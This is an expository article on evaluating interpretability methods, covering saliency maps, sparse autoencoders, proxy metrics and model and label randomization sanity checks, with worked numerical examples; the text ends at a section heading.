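# Randomization tests and proxy-metric failures in the evaluation of interpretability methods

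## How interpretability methods are scored and how a score can be tested

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out what a neural network computes and explain it in a form people can read. Training adjusts the network's many weights, which are numbers, until the network turns inputs into the right outputs. Researchers can inspect every weight, but they can't tell from a few billion multiplications why the network labeled one film review "positive" and another "negative". They have therefore developed methods that produce explanations, and they score the explanations to judge the methods.

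An interpretability method may produce convincing pictures that depend little on the network, and a score may rise without the explanations improving. Both problems concern faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Much of the testing has concerned saliency maps, which rate the parts of an input by importance, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into components.

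### Saliency maps

A saliency map, also called an attribution, gives each part of an input a number that should reflect how much that part mattered to the model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the map is a picture of the same size, bright where the pixels have high scores and dark elsewhere. For text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that gives the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. A saliency method might give "like" and "great" high scores and "this" a low one.

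*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines an input as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, the model as a function $S$ that turns $x$ into one score per class, and an explanation method as a function $E$ that turns $x$ into another list of $d$ numbers. The simplest $E$ is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how fast a class score changes when each input number changes slightly. For a model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the explanation fully specifies the model.

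Methods can disagree even here. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 4, the output is 3 + 4 = 7. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first input higher. Another common method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives (3, 4) and ranks the second input higher. Both calculations are correct, because "how much it mattered" could mean how sensitive the output is to an input, which the gradient measures, or how much the input added to the total, which the product measures.

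Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. There are $d$ unknown importance scores and only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Researchers narrow the choice by adding conditions such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output. In the example, where the output is 7, (3, 4) satisfies completeness and (3, 1) does not, but (7, 0) and (0, 7) also satisfy it, and neither is a desirable answer. Wang and colleagues treat such conditions as desirable but warn that they may not be enough for a meaningful explanation.

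### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Single numbers in that list often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time is of little use. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: the model may store more features than the list has entries, with each feature as a direction in the space of activations and each activation as a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such sums. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

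$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers, far more than $x$ has. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. Its encoder, one row of $W^{\text{enc}}$, determines when and how strongly it fires, and its decoder direction $d_j$ is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $f$ sets most of the latents to zero (the usual choice, ReLU, zeroes every negative number), and a latent at zero contributes nothing. For one mid-sized language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every entry in the activation, and had between 80 and 320 of them active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing. Early SAEs on small models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

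Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser $z$. Without the penalty, an SAE with so many latents could copy the activation and learn nothing of interest.

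Papers on SAEs then usually report two scores. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and lower means sparser. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}.$$

If the average squared distance of activations is 50 from their mean and 10 from their reconstructions, explained variance is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

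These scores measure what the training loss already optimizes. Explained variance rises whenever squared error falls, because its denominator depends only on the data. The loss penalizes $\lVert z\rVert_1$ as a smooth substitute for L0, which is a count and so gives no useful gradient for training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removes this penalty. Its TopK version keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at $k$ and leaves squared error as the whole loss.

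The overlap exists because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that researchers without such labels train SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction instead, and that most work on better SAEs then measures progress by the same two quantities. A good result on fresh activations shows that the SAE has found a compact way to represent them, but not whether that representation has anything to do with how the model works. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited number of latents, only one of them active at a time. It could hold a separate entry for every possible activation, so it would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would have no structure.

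### Why the scores are stand-ins

A proxy metric is a score that researchers use in place of a quality they cannot measure directly, called the target quality. The target quality is faithfulness for a saliency map and recovery of the model's real features for an SAE. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes that researchers need proxies because they cannot directly observe a model's decision process, and describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

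The process is unobservable in the sense that, although every weight and intermediate number can be read, there is no agreed way to translate them into a statement such as "because of the word 'great'". Many proxies roughly amount to deleting "great" and checking whether the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, compare the model's confidence with and without the highlighted tokens. But a review with words deleted is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. If confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the strangeness of the remaining text, and Wang and colleagues note that these are hard to tell apart.

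An explanation's score also depends on which ground truth it is compared with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label from the features that move the model's prediction. A faithful explanation identifies the second set. One well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so a faithful map for it would highlight the snow, even though this would look wrong to someone who knows dogs.

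People's judgments therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that judges who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects what the model did. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, also distinguish whether an explanation is faithful from whether it is convincing. If an explanation is both, and the system behind it is replaced with one that decides differently, the same text remains just as convincing but is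 no longer faithful.

Because no direct measure is available, researchers have proposed many proxies. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a systematic review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics for explanations, in 41 families, and take the number as a sign that the field has no consensus. Results can also depend heavily on choices inside a metric. Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. On a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. But the altered GPT-4 was only as good as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give a reader a very different opinion of the SAE from the other.

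### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose someone checks an explanation score against a set of existing systems and finds that the systems with better explanations score higher. Other researchers then build new systems to score well. The new systems may achieve their scores in ways that the old ones did not, in which case the original check doesn't show whether their explanations are better.

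Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark on which systems must also list the sentences that support their answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how much their answers and supporting sentences overlap with those chosen by human annotators. The researchers collected crowdworkers' ratings of ten real systems and measured how the ratings correlated with the leaderboard score in a moving twelve-month window. The correlation fell from moderately positive to weak and, for some ratings, negative. Ten systems with five raters each provide only weak evidence of a trend, and the ratings concern usefulness and clarity, not faithfulness. The result is consistent with Goodhart's law but does not show that optimisation caused the decline.

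SAEs are more exposed to proxy-metric failures than leaderboard systems are, because no community of competitors has to form first. Training directly optimizes reconstruction and sparsity from the first step, and it favors any change that lowers the loss, including changes unrelated to the model's own features.

### Three ways to test a proxy

One approach is to destroy something the explanation should depend on and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this to saliency methods in 2018 by replacing a network's weights with random values and, separately, by training networks on shuffled labels. In the two-weight model above, changing the weights from (3, 1) to (−2, 5) changes the gradient explanation completely, as it should. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, does not use the model, so its output stays the same. Scores can be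 tested in the same way. If an SAE with random parts scores about as well as a fully trained one, then the score does not detect what training added to those parts.

A more adversarial test is to raise the score without changing the explanation. Hsia and colleagues did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, keeping the model's predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs the same. Since the explanations did not improve, any gain in the score must come from something else that affects it.

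Researchers can also build a case in which they know the answer. The FunnyBirds images, on which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues base their own framework, show artificial birds whose class depends on particular parts such as the beak and wings. To find how much the wings matter to a classifier, one draws the same bird without wings and subtracts:

$$g_{\text{wings}} = f(x) - f(x \setminus \text{wings}).$$

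If the classifier's output drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the wings have an importance of 0.6, and a good explanation should assign them that value. For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations by summing directions from a set of 3,200 they had drawn themselves, so they could check whether a well-scoring SAE had found those directions.

Tests with known answers have limitations. The subtraction tests one part at a time, so if either the beak or the wings is enough for the classifier, removing just one changes nothing and both appear unimportant. The artificial case may also differ from real models in the respect that matters. Sun raises this concern about constructed tests of language models' written-out reasoning, where what counts as the true answer depends on the particular task and construction.

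### Dissociation

All three approaches look for a dissociation, a result in which either the proxy metric or its target quality changes and the other does not. The term comes from neuropsychology, where an injury that disrupts one ability but spares another suggests that the two are in some way independent. In a hypothetical example, researchers have built a case in which they can measure the target quality directly, and both the metric and the quality range from 0 to 1.

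| Condition | Proxy metric | Target quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Score raised, explanation untouched | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Explanation damaged | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The rise in the score from 0.30 to 0.70 with quality fixed at 0.60 is a single dissociation. It shows that a high score does not guarantee a good explanation, though a low score might still reliably indicate a bad one. The fall in quality from 0.60 to 0.10 with the score fixed at 0.30 is a single dissociation in the other direction. It shows that quality can fall sharply without changing the score. Together they form a double dissociation, so neither a change in the score nor the lack of one is enough to tell whether quality has changed.

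A score can still be useful in some settings even if it can change independently of the property it is meant to measure. A match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, but the thermometer still works when nobody does this. How much such a dissociation matters depends on whether the conditions that produce it also arise in ordinary use. They may well arise when people or training procedures are trying to raise the score.

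### What failing and passing mean

Failing these tests is more conclusive than passing them. Adebayo and colleagues reason from invariances, which are changes to a model or its data that don't alter an explanation. An explanation that stays the same when the weights change cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights, which is enough to reject the method for that purpose. Passing is not enough to accept a method. For example, a method could feed the network's weights into a random-number generator and display the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change of weights would produce an entirely different map, so the method would pass the weight test even though it explains nothing.

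Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar imbalance for tests that compare explanations of similar inputs. One counter-example can disprove faithfulness, while a proof would need a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input. In the SAE literature, Karvonen and colleagues likewise regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues say much the same of the standard benchmarks as a whole.

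Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model and so must diverge from it somewhere, which means a patient enough critic can find a failure in any method. They would prefer graded measures that establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, similarly argues that properties such as stability or sparsity are hypotheses, and that researchers should check whether a metric predicts performance on a specific task before relying on it. On either view, a failed test counts against a particular use of a method. For example, a map that behaves like an edge detector doesn't help debug a bird classifier, but it may be good enough for someone who only wants the bird's outline.

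## Saliency maps compared across trained, random and mislabelled networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by keeping the image the same and changing the network. In the model randomization test, they compared a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same architecture with random weights. In the label randomization test, they compared the maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, and shuffled labels have no connection with the images. A map that helps people debug a network or study what it learned should therefore change in both tests, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed.

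### The saliency methods

All of these methods start from $S$, the score that the network gives to one class before it converts its scores into probabilities. The simplest is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, and gradient times input is

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries of two lists.

The gradient describes only tiny changes around the actual input, which can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a network has one input $x$, and its score equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the input did. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path to $x$ from a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually all zeros, which represents the absence of any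 features:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big((1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x\big)\, dt.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In the example, as the input moves from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole score.

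In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. When the baseline is zero, this equals gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues print $w/2$ instead of $w$, apparently because of a stray factor in the integral. With the weights (3, 1) and inputs (1, 4) used earlier, their formula gives scores that sum to 3.5 when the output is 7, which violates completeness. The slip doesn't affect their argument, since halving every score leaves the saliency map looking the same.

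SmoothGrad reduces the speckled noise that gradient maps usually have. It adds random noise $g_i$ to the input $N$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $E$ can be any other method. Adebayo and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to both the gradient and integrated gradients.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient itself is computed. Software normally works out a gradient by starting at the output and passing numbers back through the network, layer by layer. Many layers contain ReLUs, which zero negative numbers. If a ReLU had input $y$ and receives the number $R$ from the layer above, the number $T$ that it passes down is

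$$T = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\; R & \text{for the gradient,} \\ \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\; \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\; R & \text{for guided backpropagation,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Take three ReLUs with inputs (1, 5, −1) that receive (4, −2, 3) from above. The ordinary gradient passes down (4, −2, 0), while guided backpropagation passes down (4, 0, 0). Removing the negative numbers makes for much cleaner pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of the class score. Wang and colleagues also point out that the method cannot identify parts of the input that count against a class.

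GradCAM works on a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. GradCAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, and adds them up:

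$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

GradCAM produces a blurry patch over the region that raised the class score. Guided GradCAM multiplies this patch by the guided backpropagation map, $E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$, to recover pixel-level detail.

### Networks, datasets and similarity measures

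The largest network in the main tests was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Its five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a small multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the perceptron 98.7%.

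They compared maps by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation on absolute values, which ranks the pixels of each map by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, and correlates the two sets of ranks.
- Spearman rank correlation on signed values, which ranks the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps window by window for similar local patterns.
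- The correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients (HOGs), which summarise the directions of brightness changes in each small area. These gradients concern the brightness of the map and have nothing to do with the network.

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOGs only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than digits on a plain background. To calibrate all four measures, they compared saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Every average similarity was below 0.005 in absolute value, so the measures don't produce high values by default. However, two maps could share a good deal of structure simply because they come from the same photograph, and the comparison with noise doesn't show how much similarity to expect from that alone.

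### Randomizing the weights

The main version of the model test is cascading randomization, which destroys what the network has learned from the top down:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which turns the network's final features into class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Leave the top layer random, randomize the next layer down as well, and compute the map again.
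4. Continue until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original.

For Inception v3 this took 17 stages, each covering the filters and other trained parameters in one block. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

The network's predictions become worthless at the first stage. Its lower layers still respond to the same shapes and textures, but the top layer now combines these responses arbitrarily. A map that explains the class score should therefore change at this stage.

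Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any of the networks and datasets, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example with Inception v4, trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The guided backpropagation map of one X-ray looked practically the same for the trained network and for a version with entirely random weights. A radiologist could not have used such a map to check whether the network relied on the right parts of the bone.

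How sensitive integrated gradients and gradient times input appeared to be to the network's weights depended on the similarity measure. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. Rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and HOGs also indicated that the maps stayed similar to the originals. But rank correlation on signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for both methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed the test, so by that measure all three were equally sensitive to the weights.

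The choice of measure matters for GradCAM too. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but it does not pass on all four measures. In their SSIM plot for Inception v3, GradCAM's maps are among the most similar, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. This may be because GradCAM maps are smooth, so even maps that highlight different regions look alike in most small windows.

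The result for Guided GradCAM deserves some caution. The method multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, so its output should change whenever the GradCAM map does. A conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' draft noticed that the Guided GradCAM images looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation images beside them. They had nonzero values even in a corner where the GradCAM map was zero, and the product should have been zero there too. If the same error affected the published results, the failure reported for Guided GradCAM is just the failure of guided backpropagation reported a second time.

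Cascading randomization can't show which layer a map depends on, because by the later stages most of the network is random. So Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights everywhere else. Again, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was random, and the object's shape remained visible in maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

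### A ten-pixel example

Two maps can look alike even when their signs are scrambled. Suppose an image has ten pixels, six dark with value 0 and four bright with value 1. The gradients at the four bright pixels are (2, −1, 3, −2) in the trained network and (1, 2, −3, −1) in the random network. In both networks, gradient times input is 0 at every dark pixel, whatever the gradient there, and equals the gradient at every bright pixel.

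The Spearman correlation uses the pixels' ranks from lowest to highest, with tied pixels each given the average of the positions they occupy. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the six dark pixels occupy positions 1 to 6, so each gets the rank 3.5. When they are ranked by signed value, two bright pixels are negative and fall below the dark pixels, which then occupy positions 3 to 8 and each get the rank 5.5.

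| Pixel | Score, trained | Score, random | Absolute rank, trained | Absolute rank, random | Signed rank, trained | Signed rank, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six dark pixels | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Bright pixel A | 2 | 1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Bright pixel B | −1 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Bright pixel C | 3 | −3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bright pixel D | −2 | −1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 2 |

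If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - 5.5)(s_i - 5.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - 5.5)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - 5.5)^2}},$$

since the average rank of ten pixels is 5.5. For the absolute values this gives 61.5/64.5, or about 0.95. For the signed values it gives −8/65, or about −0.12.

The 0.95 comes mostly from the image. Both maps have zeros in the same six places, and any network would produce those zeros. On the four bright pixels alone, the correlation of absolute values is only 0.33. In grayscale, which shows only the size of each score, both maps would show the same bright shape. The signs show which pixels counted for the class and which against it, and they disagree at two of the four bright pixels. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, because the gradient at a dark pixel need not be zero.

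Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger version of this calculation. They kept an ImageNet photograph $x$ fixed, drew two lists of random numbers $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The two products stayed similar even when $u$ and $v$ were very different, because the input dominated both. Real gradients usually look noisy, so a method that multiplies them by the input may mostly return the input. The same concern applies to DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two techniques for distributing a network's output over its inputs, because they approximate the product of gradient and input in ReLU networks.

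One of the conference reviewers thought the main reason to avoid methods like gradient times input was the special role they give to zero. Gradient times input always gives a black pixel a score of 0, even if the network relies on its being black. This does little harm for a white digit on a black background, where black means there is no pen stroke. If the colors were reversed, with the digit at 0 and the background at 1, every pixel of the digit would get a score of 0 and every highlight would fall on the background. The reviewer saw no reason why black should mean "nothing here" in an ordinary photograph.

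### Shuffling the labels

The label test compares two trained networks, only one of which has learned anything general about the pictures. This is a less extreme comparison than one with a random-weight network, which nobody would use. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label "2", and trained the small networks until they assigned the shuffled labels to more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorizing the images, and their accuracy on new images was no better than chance, about 10% with ten classes. The researchers then computed maps of the same test images for these networks and for networks trained on the true labels.

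CT scans illustrate the reasoning. If a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, then the original explanations did not depend on the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad. GradCAM maps also changed, highlighting more disconnected regions. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly in this test, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which looks sensible even though the network can't recognize digits. Many scores changed sign in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst who relied on visual inspection could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

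An unchanged map is weaker evidence against a method here than in the model test. One reviewer objected that the features that help a network memorize an image might also help it classify the image. For example, a network might use the loop of a particular 0 to recall its false label, in which case a map highlighting the loop would be correct for both networks. Both the reviewer and Adebayo and colleagues still expected to see some difference, but an unchanged map could mean either that the method ignores the network or that the two networks use the same parts of the image. The objection doesn't apply to guided backpropagation's results with random weights, because a random top layer combines features differently from a trained one.

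Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued that some of the model test's results were due to the tasks used in the experiments. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, warned against choosing or rejecting methods by this test alone.

### Edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data and so would necessarily fail both randomization tests. Yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps for Inception v3. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to randomization.

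In a second comparison, the researchers multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector, which blacked out everything except the edges, and computed saliency maps of the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, these maps looked much like the maps of the full photograph, so the areas outside the edges had contributed little to the full photograph's maps.

Edges often coincide with the parts of an image that people expect a classifier to use. A bird's outline includes its beak, wings and tail, so a viewer who believes that the network identified the bird by its beak will find the beak highlighted in a saliency map that traces edges. The edge detector's output would also show the beak, but that output does not explain the network.

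The reviewers did not accept that a saliency map is faulty just because it resembles edges. Neural networks do process edges, so a faithful map of a network that relied on outlines would show outlines. This seems right, so the comparison shows only that people cannot tell by looking whether a map depends on the network. The evidence that some maps don't depend on it comes from the randomization tests.

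### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

The argument that the input dominates doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) instead explains the method's behavior by showing mathematically that it approximately reconstructs the input image when the network is random, and still partly does so when the network is trained.

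Their proof starts with a small convolutional network with one layer of filters, a ReLU after each filter, and a top layer that adds up the results with weights $V$. All weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Each filter $w_i$ covers one small patch $y$ of the image at a time and is active there if $w_i \cdot y > 0$. What a patch contributes to the map is, up to scale,

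$$\sum_i h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0],$$

where $h(V) = V$ for the gradient and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for guided backpropagation.

A two-pixel example shows what this sum does. The patch is $y = (1, 0)$, and the four filters are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only (1, 2) and (1, −2) are active, because only they have a positive product with the patch. The network contains each filter twice, once with a top weight of +1 and once with −1. In the gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel, so the sum is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative top weights, so its sum is (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

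Large random networks behave in a similar way. The active filters all point to the patch's side of the space. When one averages many of them, their components in other directions cancel and only the direction of the patch remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

Guided backpropagation multiplies this by the average of $\max(V, 0)$, which is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, a positive number. Each patch therefore yields an approximate copy of itself, and the copies together form the image. The gradient multiplies by the average of $V$, which is 0, so only noise remains. This is correct because a random network has learned nothing for a saliency map to show.

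The recovery depends on the filters being small, because the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of values each one covers. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors covers 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, which is 12,288 values for a color image of 64 × 64 pixels. They tried such a network with 70,000 hidden units, and the recovered image was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

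Training changes the map, but mostly in a way that has little to do with the class. The first layer of a trained network consists largely of filters that detect edges. Patches of the image without edges don't activate these filters and so disappear from the map, leaving a partial copy made up of edges. This is why guided backpropagation maps of trained networks look like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues saw the difference in VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every detail of a photograph of a cat, and with trained weights it left out much of the background.

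The effect of training on the saliency map depended on which layers were trained. With trained weights in the lower layers and random weights in the upper ones, each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers above them made almost no difference. Randomizing only the first layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a layer near the top of the convolutional part left it clean.

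These findings qualify the statement that guided backpropagation showed no change. Its maps depend on the weights of the early layers but very little on those of the upper layers, where the network combines features into a decision about the class. Cascading randomization starts with these upper layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports the same insensitivity to later layers for a family of methods that modify backpropagation, including several versions of LRP. DeepLIFT was the only exception among the methods it examined.

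Nie and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both trained and random networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but VGG-16 now classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. A map that is nearly identical for "panda" and "busby" can't explain why the network chose either. This failure is more specific than insensitivity to random weights, and arguably more serious, because it appears in a trained network.

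### The convolutional architecture as a prior

The architecture of a convolutional network suits images even before training, when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which random networks provided useful features for classification. In another case, researchers fitted a randomly initialized network to a single damaged image and used it to remove noise or fill in missing parts. The architecture provides a prior, which is an assumption built into a system before it has any data. The convolutional prior is roughly that nearby pixels belong together and that the same patterns can occur anywhere in the picture.

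To show how this can affect a saliency map, Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$. The network slides the filter over a gray image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

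The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In an area of even brightness, they are either all active, which makes the gradient the sum of the nine weights, or all inactive, which makes it 0. Either way, every pixel in the area gets the same value. At an edge, some of the nine are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from that in the surrounding area and the edge stands out. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one.

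The analysis does not explain the main results by itself, because it concerns the plain gradient, which highlights edges in this tiny network but passed the tests in the deep ones. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to many stacked layers. One reviewer found the argument rather loose, and another pointed out that a single convolutional layer with pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a map that shows edges describes it correctly. Nie and colleagues' account is more useful for telling the methods apart, because they trace the cause to the step that guided backpropagation adds to the gradient.

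A saliency map that stays the same when the weights change may still reflect the network's architecture, which is also part of the model. For this reason, a reviewer asked Adebayo and colleagues to write that methods that fail the test are insensitive to the model's parameters, rather than to its properties in general. Adebayo and colleagues advise using such methods only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Knowing the architecture is not enough to explain why a trained network misclassified a particular photograph, because a network with the same architecture and different weights might have classified it correctly.

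## What the randomization test can and cannot show

The result of a model randomization test depends on which task the network learned, which layers the researcher randomizes first, and how the researcher measures the similarity between maps. Critics have questioned all three choices, and how much each objection matters depends on what the test is for. Some researchers use it to reject methods whose maps stay the same when the weights change. Others use it to rank methods, preferring those whose maps change most. Ranking requires a much stronger assumption, that the amount of change tracks the quality of the explanation.

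### Images with only one object

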